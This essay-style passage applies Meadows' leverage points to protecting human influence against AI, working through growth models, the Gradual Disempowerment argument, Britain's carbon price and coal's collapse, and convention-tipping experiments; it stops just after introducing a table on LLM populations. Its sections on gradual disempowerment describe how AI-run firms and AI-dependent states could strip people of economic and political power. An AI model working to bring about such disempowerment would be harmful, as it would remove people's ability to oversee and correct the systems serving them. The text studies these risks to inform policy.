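# Taxes, Transfers and Compute Cutoffs as Protection Against Human Disempowerment by AI

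## Meadows' claim about numbers, and how people could lose influence to AI

People have influence over economies and governments partly because both need their work. Artificial intelligence (AI) that does this work more cheaply could reduce that influence. Researchers use *disempowerment* to mean that people lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. Suggested protections include taxes on automation, regular cash payments to the public, and laws that apply only to AI models trained with more than a given amount of computation. Much of the debate over these measures is about numbers, such as the tax rate or the size of the payment.

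Donella Meadows (1941–2001), an American environmental scientist and the lead author of *The Limits to Growth*, thought people expect far too much of numbers like these. In her essay *Leverage Points* (1999), she ranked twelve kinds of intervention in a complex system by their power to change how it behaves, and she put numbers last. She allowed an exception, and much of the case for taxes, transfers and cutoffs as a lasting protection depends on it.

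### Stocks, flows and loops

Meadows introduced her terms with a bathtub. The water in the tub is a *stock*, a quantity that accumulates or drains over time. The *flows* are the water coming in from the faucet and the water going out through the drain. The level rises as long as more water comes in than goes out, so turning the faucet halfway down may only delay an overflow. Money in a bank account, carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and a government's debt are also stocks.

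In a *balancing loop*, a change sets off effects that reduce it. For example, a bather watches the water rise and closes the faucet as it nears the right height. In a *reinforcing loop*, the effects make the change larger. Interest adds to a savings account, for example, and the larger balance earns more interest. The bathtub would have a reinforcing loop if its faucet opened wider as the water rose.

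*Gain* is how strongly a loop responds to each unit of change. In the savings account, the gain is the interest rate. At 5 percent, every extra 100 dollars earns 5 more within a year. Balancing loops also have gain, so a bather who turns the faucet sharply for each centimetre of error has a higher gain than one who barely touches it. Most systems that matter to policy contain both reinforcing and balancing loops, and whether they grow, settle or shrink depends on which kind is stronger at the time. For example, a population grows while births outnumber deaths, though both loops run throughout.

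A *parameter* is a number that sets how strongly or how fast part of a system responds. Interest rates, tax rates, benefit levels and legal limits are all parameters.

### The bottom of the list

Meadows guessed that up to 99 percent of attention goes to parameters, and wrote that they "rarely change behavior". By behaviour she meant the pattern of the whole system over time. She argued that changing a parameter seldom gets a stagnant system moving or stops one that is growing out of control.

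One of her examples was the national debt of the United States. Congress and the president often fight over taxes and spending, the flows that shrink and swell the debt. She wrote that the debt kept growing under either party, just at different rates. The federal budget was actually in surplus when the essay came out, but the surpluses ended in 2001 and the deficits returned. She made the same point about the Federal Reserve, whose changes to interest rates have not ended the business cycle, and about Los Angeles, where decades of very strict standards had made the air less dirty but not clean.

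Meadows granted that parameters matter, especially in the short term and to the people directly affected. In Los Angeles, for example, less dirty air is a real gain for anyone with asthma. Her complaint was that the same traffic, industry and sprawl kept producing smog, though at a lower level.

Meadows' figure of 99 percent is rhetorical; she began the sentence at 90 and raised it twice. *Leverage points for sustainability transformation* (Dorninger, Abson and colleagues, 2020) classified the interventions in 301 empirical studies of food and energy systems. Parameters accounted for 41 percent, feedback loops for 17, the design of the system (such as its rules and information flows) for 37, and its goals and underlying beliefs for 5. The parameter group combined the three lowest items on Meadows' list, including physical structures, so 41 percent probably overstates the share that were numbers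 in Meadows' sense. *How do local authority plans to tackle obesity reflect systems thinking?* (Taheem, Woods-Townsend and colleagues, 2022) sorted the actions in the obesity plans of ten English local authorities and placed most of them under numbers. Few of the plans addressed feedback loops.

Numbers do attract a great deal of attention in at least these two fields, though far less than 99 percent of it in the research that Dorninger's team reviewed. Neither study tested the more important half of the claim, because both teams used Meadows' ranking to sort interventions and did not compare how well the interventions at each rank worked.

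Her exception is that a parameter gains leverage when it enters a range that triggers an item higher on the list. Her examples were interest rates and birth rates, which set the gain of reinforcing loops. She also thought such ranges are rarer than people suppose, because most systems have evolved or been designed to stay far from them.

Four of the higher items on Meadows' list bear on taxes, transfers and cutoffs. From least to most powerful, they are the strength of balancing loops compared with the disturbances they must correct, the gain of reinforcing loops, who has access to what information, and the rules of the system, including its incentives and punishments. A tax can fall under more than one of these. Meadows listed pollution taxes among the ways to strengthen a balancing loop, and she valued progressive income taxes because they weaken the loop by which wealth brings more wealth.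 The power of a change depends on what it sets off, so creating such a tax may be fairly powerful, while moving its rate from 20 to 22 percent may do almost nothing.

### The same cut, with different results

A small calculation shows when a number crosses into Meadows' exception. Let A be an index of AI's influence. It grows through a reinforcing loop: organisations that rely on AI earn more, and spend part of the earnings on more AI. Call the gain of that loop g, in percent a year. Regulation, strikes and customers who insist on dealing with a person work against it and remove b percent a year. The index then changes at the rate

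dA/dt = (g − b) × A

and it grows if g is larger than b and shrinks if g is smaller. Suppose b is 5, and a tax on automation takes two percentage points off g.

| Gain g | Correction b | Net change per year | Time to double or halve | Index after 50 years, starting at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | +5% | doubles in 14 years | 1,218 |
| 8% | 5% | +3% | doubles in 23 years | 448 |
| 6% | 5% | +1% | doubles in 69 years | 165 |
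| 4% | 5% | −1% | halves in 69 years | 61 |

Cutting g from 10 to 8 lengthens the doubling time of AI's influence from about 14 years to about 23, but the influence still grows without limit. Cutting g from 6 to 4 turns growth into decline. Both cuts have the same proportional effect, leaving the index after 50 years at 37 percent of what it would otherwise have been. But only the cut from 6 to 4 takes g below 5 and so changes which loop prevails. Here 5 is a *critical value*, meaning a value at which a system's behaviour changes in kind. An economist who measured the tax's effect at a single date could not tell whether g had fallen below 5.

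Slowing growth is useful even if growth continues, because it gives balancing loops more time to act. This is partly why Meadows ranked reducing the gain of a reinforcing loop above strengthening a balancing loop. Nine extra years before AI's influence doubles may or may not be enough for a legislature to do something more lasting.

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that b stays at 5. Resistance might increase as AI gains influence. If b rises by one percentage point each time the index doubles, then with g at 8, growth stops when the index reaches 800, because b has also reached 8. With g at 6, it stops at 200. The balancing loop stops growth in both cases, and the tax affects the level at which this happens.

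AI's influence might instead weaken the resistance as it grows. If b falls by one point each time the index doubles, from 5 at 100 to 3 at 400, then a g of 4 shrinks AI's influence at 100 but lets it grow at 400. Suppose a government repeals its tax when the index is at 100, which raises g from 4 to 6, and restores the tax sixty years later. The index passes 200 after about 48 years, and above that level returning g to 4 no longer brings it down. This is *hysteresis*, in which undoing a change in a parameter does not undo its effect.

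Nobody knows g or b for AI, and researchers have proposed some measures of its influence but haven't agreed on one. Still, the calculation shows that the disagreement about disempowerment is over how b changes as A rises.

### How people could lose influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence to AI without a machine revolt or a sudden leap in AI abilities. Its premise is that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People deliberately steer these systems by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on human work and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

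In the economy, firms depend on people's spending, and people depend mainly on pay from work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and pay for work has made up about 60 percent for over a century. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because customers can pay for it, and customers can pay mainly because they do useful work themselves. If AI does that work, wages are no longer people's main source of money, and firms lose much of their reason to make what people want.

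States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Drawing on historians and political scientists, Kulveit and colleagues argue that rulers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. Even a dictatorship needs people to serve as police, and they can refuse orders. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies and its security from automated surveillance and weapons would depend on its citizens much less. The nearest existing case is the *rentier state*, which is financed mainly by income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on its people. A similar limit applies to culture, since ideas that badly harmed the communities holding them have tended to disappear along with those communities. That limit would weaken if AI systems could keep such ideas in circulation by themselves.

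Several reinforcing loops connect these changes. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying and persuasion to win policies that let them replace more. Workers and employers who expect a task to be automated stop investing in the skill, which makes automating the task more attractive. Competition adds pressure because a firm or country that keeps people in charge may lose ground to one that does not. Kulveit and colleagues reject the idea that states, markets and cultures will keep one another in check, because the channels through which a state restrains companies also let companies influence the state, and work equally well for or against the public. A remedy can also create a new vulnerability. For example, if the state shares out the wealth that AI produces, people come to depend on the state's goodwill.

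The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than today, thanks to investments or a basic income, while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials. A cash transfer could prevent absolute disempowerment without slowing the relative kind.

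In terms of the calculation above, Kulveit and colleagues hold that b falls as A rises. People such as voters, strikers, customers and reluctant policemen would correct AI's growing influence, but their power to do so comes from others' dependence on them, which AI removes.

This also explains why Kulveit and colleagues expect little from taxes and limits. They would consider a progressive tax on AI revenue, which would fund transfers and subsidise human participation in key sectors. They would also consider mandatory human oversight and restrictions on what AI systems may own or decide. But they expect measures that limit AI's influence to "serve mostly as stopgaps". Such measures sacrifice some of the value AI could produce, and the greater the sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to evade them. They also work poorly unless most countries adopt them, since a country that holds back may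 end up weaker than less scrupulous rivals. Evasion is a balancing loop that acts on the policy. It grows with the tax rate, so a legislature cannot just raise the rate until g drops below b. Kulveit and colleagues add that stopgaps may still be important steps towards sturdier measures.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) draws a more urgent lesson from the same argument. It argues for a token tax, a levy on the units of text or other data that an AI model processes. Citing Kulveit and colleagues, it concludes that governments must pass such a tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. If b does fall over time, the hysteresis example shows why acting early is sound advice. However, the paper attributes the lost incentive to states' reliance on taxes on AI capital, and a successful token tax would be another source of revenue that does not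 depend on citizens' work.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues from plausible mechanisms and historical parallels. It does not estimate how strong any of the loops is, and it lists as an open question the points beyond which human influence would be critically compromised. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that takes the problem seriously, says in its overview, also titled *Gradual disempowerment*, that it is very uncertain how likely the scenarios are. The overview also includes an objection that Kulveit and colleagues do not refute, which is that if people avoid the other dangers of advanced AI, the AI systems themselves might help them deal with this one.

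People can depend on AI without being disempowered by it. They often delegate decisions and keep the means to take them back, as shareholders do with managers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause a catastrophe, treats disempowerment as permanent only if people lose effective influence and also lose, for good, every realistic means of restoring it. The second loss is a strong form of hysteresis, and evidence that people rely heavily on AI does not establish it.

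### Whether people would push back

The most direct objection to the gradual scenarios comes from Jedlička (2026). In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he argues that Kulveit and colleagues, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in a similar account, include only feedback that reinforces the risk and leave out the balancing loops that would hinder it. In his reading, they portray a society that slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", which is not how societies have responded to disruptive technology before.

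Jedlička named several mechanisms that could produce the opposition. People act on what they believe a technology will do to them, sometimes long before it happens, and shared beliefs can turn into movements. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s, and in 2023 American screenwriters demanded rules on AI in their dispute with the studios. Psychologists have found that people who feel they are losing a freedom are motivated to reassert it. Institutions also differ. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's ruling party tightly controls both companies and public debate, so AI will probably spread at different speeds and meet different obstacles. Jedlička's "social singularity" is the point at which reactions to the *expected* arrival of very powerful AI become strong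 enough to redirect its development.

The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues did discuss protest, revolution and institutional checks, and argued that AI would weaken all of them. But they discussed revolt only briefly, relying mostly on the prediction that automated surveillance would contain it, and a scenario in which hundreds of millions of people lose their livelihoods calls for a fuller discussion. The historical cases support Jedlička's view that resistance would arise, but they are less useful for judging whether it would succeed, and he conceded that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. The screenwriters' case supports both sides, because a strike works while the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear.

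Jedlička expects b to rise with A, at least in some countries and for some time, while Kulveit and colleagues expect it to fall. Both could be right if opposition grows while workers are still hard to replace and fades once they are not. A tax or a limit would then matter most in the years between. Jedlička gives no way to tell which path is more likely and accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment. He also warns that a suppressed uprising can entrench the order it opposed.

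### Critical values and legal cutoffs

A *cutoff* is a number in a law above which obligations apply. It is easy to confuse with a critical value, especially in AI policy, because laws and bills often identify the most powerful models by their *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them.

The speed at which cars start to skid on a bend is a critical value that depends on the curve, the tyres and the rain. The speed limit on the sign is a cutoff. The highway authority may try to set the limit a little below the speed at which cars skid, and may misjudge it, but changing the limit does not change the tyres' grip. Similarly, a legislature can attach duties to any amount of training compute, but a model's abilities and people's influence over it need not change at that amount.

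A cutoff can still change behaviour by triggering rules, and often duties to disclose information, both of which rank well above parameters on Meadows' list. It also gives companies a reason to stay just below the threshold. A parameter can have a critical value that no statute mentions. For example, a tax on machines may have little effect at most rates but a large effect at the rate where employing people becomes cheaper for many firms at once.

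Three questions follow for any tax rate, benefit or cutoff that is supposed to protect people's influence.

1. Did the number change the *pace*? The outcome then keeps moving in the same direction, sooner or later than it otherwise would, as when g falls from 10 to 8.
2. Did it change the *level*? The system then settles at a different point while the same loops hold it there, as in Los Angeles, where the air became less dirty and stayed unclean.
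3. Did it change *which loop prevails*? Growth then turns into decline, or the reverse. A new direction that persists after the number has gone back to its old value is especially strong evidence, since a mere change of pace would end with its cause.

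## Britain's carbon price and the end of coal power

In 2012 coal generated about 40 percent of Britain's electricity, and in 2025 it generated none. Between those years, the government introduced a tax on the carbon dioxide from power stations and raised it to £18 a tonne. Coal declined much faster after the rate nearly doubled in 2015, and it has not come back. The tax is a good test case for Meadows' exception because its rate may have crossed a critical value.

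### The tax and its rates

British power stations had belonged to the EU's emissions trading system since 2005. The EU capped total emissions, and companies traded allowances, each permitting one tonne of carbon dioxide. A recession and a glut of allowances then made the price collapse. In 2011 the British government decided to add its own tax on generators' fuel, so that the two charges together would reach a minimum called the carbon price floor. HM Treasury (2011) planned a floor of about £16 a tonne in 2013, rising in a straight line to £30 in 2020, both in 2009 prices. The target for 2030 was £70, according to Hirst's *Carbon Price Floor (CPF) and the price support mechanism* (2018), a briefing for members of parliament. The tax rate for each year was that year's target minus the EU allowance price the Treasury expected.

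Cheap allowances therefore meant a higher tax. In 2011 the Treasury expected to charge £9.86 in 2015–16, but it charged almost twice that. *Environmental Taxes Bulletin historical rates* lists £4.94 from April 2013, £9.55 from April 2014, £18.08 from April 2015 and £18.00 from April 2016. The Treasury had provisionally planned further increases to £21.20 and £24.62, but dropped them in 2014 after employers complained that their European competitors paid far less for carbon.

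| Year | Tax per tonne, from April | Coal's share of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | none | 40% |
| 2014 | £9.55 | 30% |
| 2015 | £18.08 | 23% |
| 2016 | £18.00 | 9% |
| 2017 | £18.00 | 7% |
| 2025 | £18.00 | 0% |

The shares for 2012 and 2017 come from Leroutier's *Carbon Pricing and Power Sector Decarbonisation* (2021). Those for 2014 and 2015 are provisional government statistics reported by the energy consultancy Alfa Energy Group in *Decline in coal generation*, and the 2016 figure is from Coventry City Council's *The UK's changing energy mix*. Coal lost about ten percentage points in the two years to 2014, then about thirteen in 2016 alone, when gas replaced all of the lost share. According to the official energy digest, *DUKES 2026 Chapter 2* (2026), the last coal plant, Ratcliffe-on-Soar in Nottinghamshire, closed on 30 September 2024.

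### Which plants run first

Electricity is hard to store in bulk, so supply has to match demand at every moment. Power plants run roughly in *merit order*, from the lowest cost of producing one more unit of electricity to the highest. Wind, solar and nuclear plants come first because their extra units cost little, and coal and gas plants compete to supply the rest. Construction costs do not affect a plant's place in the order, since the owner has already spent that money.

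A carbon price raises the running cost of both fuels, but it raises coal's more, because coal emits about twice as much per unit of electricity. Let F be the cost of the fuel needed for one megawatt-hour of electricity, E the tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted, and P the carbon price. Coal power then costs F(coal) + P × E(coal), and gas power costs F(gas) + P × E(gas). The two are equal when

P = (F(gas) − F(coal)) / (E(coal) − E(gas))

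This is the *switching price*, the fuel-cost gap divided by the emissions gap. Below it coal runs first, and above it gas does.

Leroutier's data make it possible to work out a rough value. Between 2005 and 2012, British coal cost an average of €10.10 per megawatt-hour of heat, and gas cost €20.10. Power plants lose more than half of this heat. Coal plants emitted about 0.89 tonnes per megawatt-hour of electricity and gas plants about 0.40, while the official tax rates for each fuel imply 0.31 tonnes per megawatt-hour of coal burned and 0.184 for gas. A coal plant therefore burned about 2.87 megawatt-hours of coal to make one of electricity, and a gas plant about 2.17 of gas. At €1.20 to the pound, the fuel cost £24.20 for coal and £36.40 for gas. The switching price was then

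(36.40 − 24.20) / (0.89 − 0.40) ≈ £25 a tonne

The table shows the running costs at several carbon prices, with a last column for gas that is 10 percent cheaper.

| Carbon price per tonne | Coal, per MWh | Gas, per MWh | Gas if 10% cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | £28.60 | £38.40 | £34.80 |
| £15 | £37.50 | £42.40 | £38.80 |
| £23 | £44.70 | £45.60 | £42.00 |
| £28 | £49.10 | £47.60 | £44.00 |

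The middle two rows are close to what British generators paid before and after the April 2015 increase. Barich's *Carbon floor price hits UK coal* gives the total afterwards as about £23, including the EU allowance.

Raising the carbon price from £5 to £15 adds nearly £9 to the cost of coal power, but coal still runs before gas at both gas prices in the table. The increase cuts the coal owner's profit and barely changes which fuel the country burns. At the lower gas price, raising the carbon price from £15 to £23 makes gas run first, and a further rise to £28 only widens gas's lead. This fits the view of the Committee on Climate Change, the government's official adviser, which Hirst reports expected the freeze at £18 to have only a marginal effect on emissions.

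The £25 estimate is for average plants. *Fuel mix disclosure data table 2025* (2025) gives official 2024–25 emissions of 919 grams per kilowatt-hour for coal and 382 for gas, which would lower the estimate to about £18 at the same fuel prices. Plants also differ in efficiency, so the best gas plants undercut the worst coal plants first. In practice, the critical value is a narrow range of carbon prices over which the fuel mix changes quickly.

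*Upward-scaling tipping cascades to meet climate goals* (Sharpe and Lenton, 2021) compares the actual carbon price with the switching price over time. Britain's carbon price was above the switching price from late 2015 to 2018, while the EU's was above it for only a few months in 2017. The British tax had not changed since April 2015, so Britain's carbon price probably rose above the switching price because cheaper gas had lowered the latter. The tax had already closed most of the gap, and it then kept the carbon price above the switching price for years.

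### From fewer hours to demolition

A coal plant has to pay for staff, maintenance and its grid connection however little it runs. If it runs half as many hours and earns half as much on each unit, it has only a quarter as much money to cover these costs. By 2016 coal had become an occasional source of power for times of peak demand, according to Electric Insights' *2016*. The analyst Peter Atherton, quoted by Sharpe and Lenton, said in April 2016 that the higher tax had moved coal "from barely profitable to loss-making".

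Three coal plants closed in spring 2016, a year after the tax increase, according to Carbon Brief's *Two charts show how UK coal use is collapsing* (2017). Leroutier collected the official reasons for closing two large plants around this time. They were carbon costs and high charges for using the grid at Longannet in Scotland, and carbon costs and falling market prices at Rugeley in Staffordshire.

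Sharpe and Lenton describe this as two *tipping points*, where a small push produces a large response and reinforcing loops take over. The first was the reversal of the merit order, which higher gas prices could have undone. The second came when coal plants became unprofitable, which led owners to demolish them.

The second step fits Meadows' exception better than the first. The first, a change in the merit order, only changes the ranking of plants and needs no feedback. In the second, a profitable plant earns the money for the repairs that keep it profitable, while a plant making losses has less money for repairs, which makes further losses more likely. Each closure also left more demand for the remaining coal plants, a balancing loop that may partly explain why the last one survived until 2024.

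Sharpe and Lenton also suggest that the change could spread abroad. In 2017 Britain helped launch the Powering Past Coal Alliance. By the time they wrote, its members had more than a third of the coal capacity in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If the alliance makes investors warier of coal, borrowing for new coal plants could become more expensive than borrowing for renewables. This part of their argument is more speculative, and they say only that success at home "arguably" gave the government the confidence to start the campaign. Sharpe was then working in the government's climate summit unit.

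The evidence for hysteresis within Britain is stronger. In April 2026 ministers announced that they would abolish the tax in April 2028 because coal had been "driven off the grid" (Hansard's *Written Statements*, 2026). Fuel prices have meanwhile moved in coal's favour. According to official forecasters cited in Carbon Brief's *UK budget 2026* (2026), fossil-fuel prices rose by 83 percent in the year to September 2026. If coal and gas both rose by that proportion, the switching price and the gap between the two fuels' prices also rose by 83 percent. Ten years earlier this would have pushed coal back towards the front of the merit order, but Britain no longer has any coal plants.

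Legal rules, as well as demolition, stand in the way of coal's return. The reform that introduced the tax also banned new coal plants unless they capture their carbon, and the government later set a 2025 deadline for ending coal power. Meadows ranked rules well above parameters such as tax rates. Repealing the tax in 2028 will therefore be a poor test of whether it could have kept coal out by itself.

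### How much the tax did

Other changes also hurt coal in the same years. Renewables' share of generation rose from 11 percent in 2012 to 19 percent in 2014, before the large tax increase, according to *Progress in Decarbonising Electricity Generation in Great Britain 2012-2014*, by DECC, then the energy ministry. Gas became cheaper, electricity demand fell, and Drax, the largest coal plant, converted half of its units to burn biomass.

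EU air-pollution rules are the hardest cause to separate from the tax. Owners of old plants could avoid the emission limits by agreeing to run them for no more than 20,000 hours from 2008 and to close them by the end of 2015. The carbon price crossed the switching price at almost the same time as that deadline, so we cannot tell from the date of coal's collapse which of them caused it.

Leroutier dealt with this by building a "synthetic" Britain, a weighted mix of five other EU countries whose power-station emissions had closely followed Britain's before 2013. Ireland made up about half of it. All five had the same EU rules and allowance price as Britain, but not the British tax. She also chose the mix so that emissions from plants due to close under the pollution rules were similar in the real and synthetic Britain.

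Leroutier estimated that the tax cut power-station emissions by an average of 20.5 to 26 percent a year from 2013 to 2017. The lower figure leaves out the biomass conversions and makes generous allowances for other new policies and for emissions that moved abroad. Total emissions from British power stations fell by 57 percent between 2012 and 2017, so other causes accounted for much of the fall. When she repeated the analysis for 13 other countries, as if each had introduced the tax, Britain stood out most, but with so few countries there is a 7 percent probability of that happening by chance.

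The timing of the effect also suggests a critical value. Leroutier's cumulative figures imply that the tax prevented 36 to 51 million tonnes of emissions over its first three years and about 64 to 69 million in 2016 alone, even though the rate had hardly changed since April 2015. The effect would not have jumped like this if it were simply proportional to the rate. However, delayed closures or the pollution deadline could also explain the jump.

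Her breakdown by type of plant shows roughly how much of the estimate depends on that deadline. The lower estimate, before the allowance for emissions abroad, includes cuts of about 45 million tonnes at plants that stayed open and mostly burned less coal, about 50 million from other plants closing or never opening, and 64 million from plants that had opted out of the pollution limits. The opted-out plants closed in Britain, while many in other countries kept running past the deadline. Leroutier concludes that the tax hastened the British closures, but stricter British enforcement of the EU rule would look the same in her data. Without the cuts at these plants, the estimate would be about 40 percent smaller.

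Closures were therefore a large part of the effect, which helps explain why another study found a much smaller one. Abrell, Kosch and Rausch credited the tax with cutting emissions by only 26 million tonnes up to 2016, against Leroutier's estimate of 100 to 120 million. They counted only large plants that ran throughout the period, so they measured the change in running order but left out the plants that the tax helped to close.

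Her study is weaker on renewables. She shows that two new support schemes could have cut emissions by only a few million tonnes by 2017, but most of the early growth in wind and solar power did not come from those schemes. If Britain expanded renewables faster than the comparison countries for reasons unrelated to the tax, some of the cuts she attributes to the tax may have come from renewables. A large error is less likely because her result stayed the same size when she also matched the countries on earlier growth in renewable capacity.

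The tax greatly affected when coal plants closed, and for several years it kept coal less competitive than gas, so it probably did more than change the pace of coal's decline. But pollution rules and renewables had already weakened the coal industry, and a rate of £18 might have done much less to a healthy one.

### Why the critical value could be found in advance

Sharpe and Lenton identified the tipping point afterwards, but argue that policymakers could find others beforehand by looking for the price at which a clean technology becomes cheaper than the one it replaces. Their second example is Norway, where taxes made most electric cars cheaper to buy than similar petrol cars. When they wrote, electric cars had over half the market there, more than ten times the share in almost any other country. Norway also offered other incentives, and Sharpe and Lenton accept that removing the tax advantage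 could have reversed the change.

British electricity was an unusually easy case. Coal and gas plants are close substitutes, because a customer cannot tell which one supplied a megawatt-hour. The cost gap between them can be calculated from published fuel prices and each plant's known fuel use and emissions. It was also narrow, at about £12 per megawatt-hour in the calculation above, so a moderate tax could close it. Gas plants were already standing idle, a condition that Misum's *Carbon pricing and power sector decarbonization in the UK*, a summary of Leroutier's work, describes as important for repeating the result elsewhere. Without them, the tax would have made electricity more expensive long before it replaced any coal. The cost gap between people and AI is harder to estimate because it differs from task to task, and people's willingness to abandon a social convention has no market price.

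The Treasury does not seem to have been aiming for the switching price. It said the tax was meant to encourage investment in low-carbon power, and its targets of £30 and £70 were for the combined price of the tax and the EU allowance. Coal's share collapsed when the combined price was only about £23. Economists usually recommend setting a carbon price equal to the estimated harm from a tonne of emissions, and Sharpe and Lenton point out that there is no reason for that figure to coincide with a tipping point in any particular industry.

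Even a government that aimed for the switching price would have had trouble keeping the carbon price above it, because the switching price moves with fuel prices and the Treasury set its tax rates up to three years ahead. In the calculation above, a 10 percent change in the gas price moves the switching price by about £7 a tonne, nearly as much as the tax increase of April 2015.

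## Experiments on when a minority or an incentive changes a social convention

A *social convention* is a way of behaving that people follow mainly because others do, such as shaking hands or driving on the left. Anyone who departs from it alone faces awkwardness, disapproval or a collision, so each person who conforms gives the others a reason to conform. A convention can therefore persist even when most people would like to replace it. As *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* points out, the first people to change are often worse off for it, even when others share their reasons for changing.

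The same loop can also end the convention. Each dissenter makes dissent a little easier for the next person, and once enough people have abandoned the convention, those who still follow it are worse off than those who don't. A convention may therefore have a critical value, as coal power did, but nobody can calculate it from published prices. Researchers have looked for this value in experiments by varying either the number of dissenters or the reward for changing.

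### A group of ten

The usual explanation is the *threshold model*, which the sociologist Mark Granovetter set out in 1978. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must abandon the convention before that person will.

Suppose ten managers interview every job applicant themselves, though an AI system could do it. Each will hand the interviews to the AI once a certain number of colleagues have done so, and these thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The manager with a threshold of 0 switches regardless of the others. Nobody follows, because everyone else needs at least two colleagues to have switched.

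Now suppose a small bonus for saving time lowers one manager's threshold from 2 to 1. That manager joins the first, which makes two, so a third joins, and so on until all ten use the AI. The same happens if an enthusiast who always uses the AI replaces the most reluctant manager. In both cases, the number of managers using the AI rises from one to ten, although only one threshold changed.

Withdrawing the bonus does not undo the change, an effect called hysteresis. The manager's threshold returns to 2, but nine colleagues now use the AI, so the manager keeps using it. The outcome also depends on everyone else's thresholds. If the two managers with thresholds of 2 had needed five colleagues to go first, the same bonus would have achieved nothing.

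### Committed minorities

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a minority could overturn a convention just by refusing to follow it. The researchers recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and each entered a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Nobody knew how large the group was or saw what other pairs chose, but every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then added confederates who always entered the same alternative name.

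In five groups, the confederates made up no more than 21 percent, and by the last round an average of 6 percent of the other participants were using the new name. In the other five groups, the confederates made up 25 to 31 percent, and most of the other participants in every group switched. Even where the confederates made up 25 to 27 percent, 72 to 100 percent of the other participants used the new name. In one matched pair, the attempt to change the name failed in one group and succeeded in the other, which had one more confederate.

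The change was sharp, but an experiment with ten groups gives only a rough estimate of the critical value. Centola and colleagues also built a model in which people choose the name that would have earned them the most in the encounters they remember. When people remembered about 12 encounters, which fitted the participants' behaviour, the critical value in a large group was 24.3 percent. It was lower with shorter memories and higher with longer ones, but stayed well below half even when people remembered more than a hundred encounters.

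Centola and colleagues did not expect 25 percent to hold everywhere. Earlier theories and observational studies had suggested critical values from 10 to 40 percent. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) reports simulations in which the result also depends on who meets whom and how people move around. The experiment's participants also had no attachment to the names. When Centola and colleagues gave the people in their model a bias towards the old convention, the critical value rose only slightly. But that bias is a weak substitute for attachments such as a doctor's pride in a skill or a defendant's belief that judges should be human.

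### Rewards and expectations

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied conventions that had become harmful, whereas Centola's participants had no reason to prefer one name to another. They divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, most of them with 20 members. In each round, students met in pairs and chose blue or green. At first blue paid everyone more, and every group settled on it. Then, at random times, green began to pay individual students more, until the whole group would have gained by switching. Two students who chose different colours both paid a penalty. Each student's penalty was larger the more people in the group chose the other colour, so the first to switch paid the most.

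Let b be the extra reward for choosing green, p the largest possible penalty, and q the share of the group choosing green. Suppose the penalty is p multiplied by the share choosing the other colour. A student who chooses green meets a blue player with probability 1 − q and then loses p(1 − q), an expected loss of p(1 − q)². For a student who chooses blue, the expected loss is pq². The difference between them is p(1 − 2q), and green pays better once b exceeds it. This happens when q rises above

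q* = 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p

For example, if the reward is 40 percent of the largest penalty, green becomes the better choice once 30 percent of the group has switched.

The group still has to reach that share. Some people switch before switching benefits them, because they like taking risks, dislike conforming or hope to bring others along. Andreoni and colleagues made assumptions about how common this is and predicted that a group would always change if q* was below 35 percent, and that the chance of change would quickly fall to zero above that. They tested six groups in each of nine conditions.

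| What the researchers changed | Share needed, q* | Groups that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger reward | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Opinion poll on the preferred colour | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about what most people preferred | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Groups of 10 | 43% | 3 of 6 |
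| Bonus for the earliest to adopt the winning colour | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster news of others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The larger reward clearly changed which colour prevailed, but the increase was not small. According to the formula, b rose from 14 to 40 percent of p. No group had a q* between 30 and 43 percent, so the evidence for a sharp break at 35 percent comes largely from the model. The model did predict the outcome correctly in 23 of the 24 groups in the first four rows.

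The opinion poll is the most interesting case because it left every reward and penalty unchanged. The students already knew how quickly preferences were shifting, so the poll probably worked by convincing them that others were ready to act. It moved the critical value of q* from below 43 percent to above it in most groups. This fits Meadows' ranking, which places access to information well above numbers. Faster news of others' choices was less useful. It reduced the number of attempts to start a change, apparently because students quickly saw that most people were still choosing blue.

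When students could set the penalty for failing to match, they set it too high and raised it over time, partly to avoid the costs of the transition. Even in groups that did change, most students who switched early would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue.

### Groups of language models

Conventions also form among AI systems. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had copies of a language model play a similar game in groups of 24 or 48. Each copy received a record of its last few rounds and chose one of two letters, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. Once a whole group used one letter, the researchers made some copies always choose the other.

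The table shows how many committed copies it took to overturn each letter. The "stronger" letter is the one that groups settled on more often when they started without a convention.

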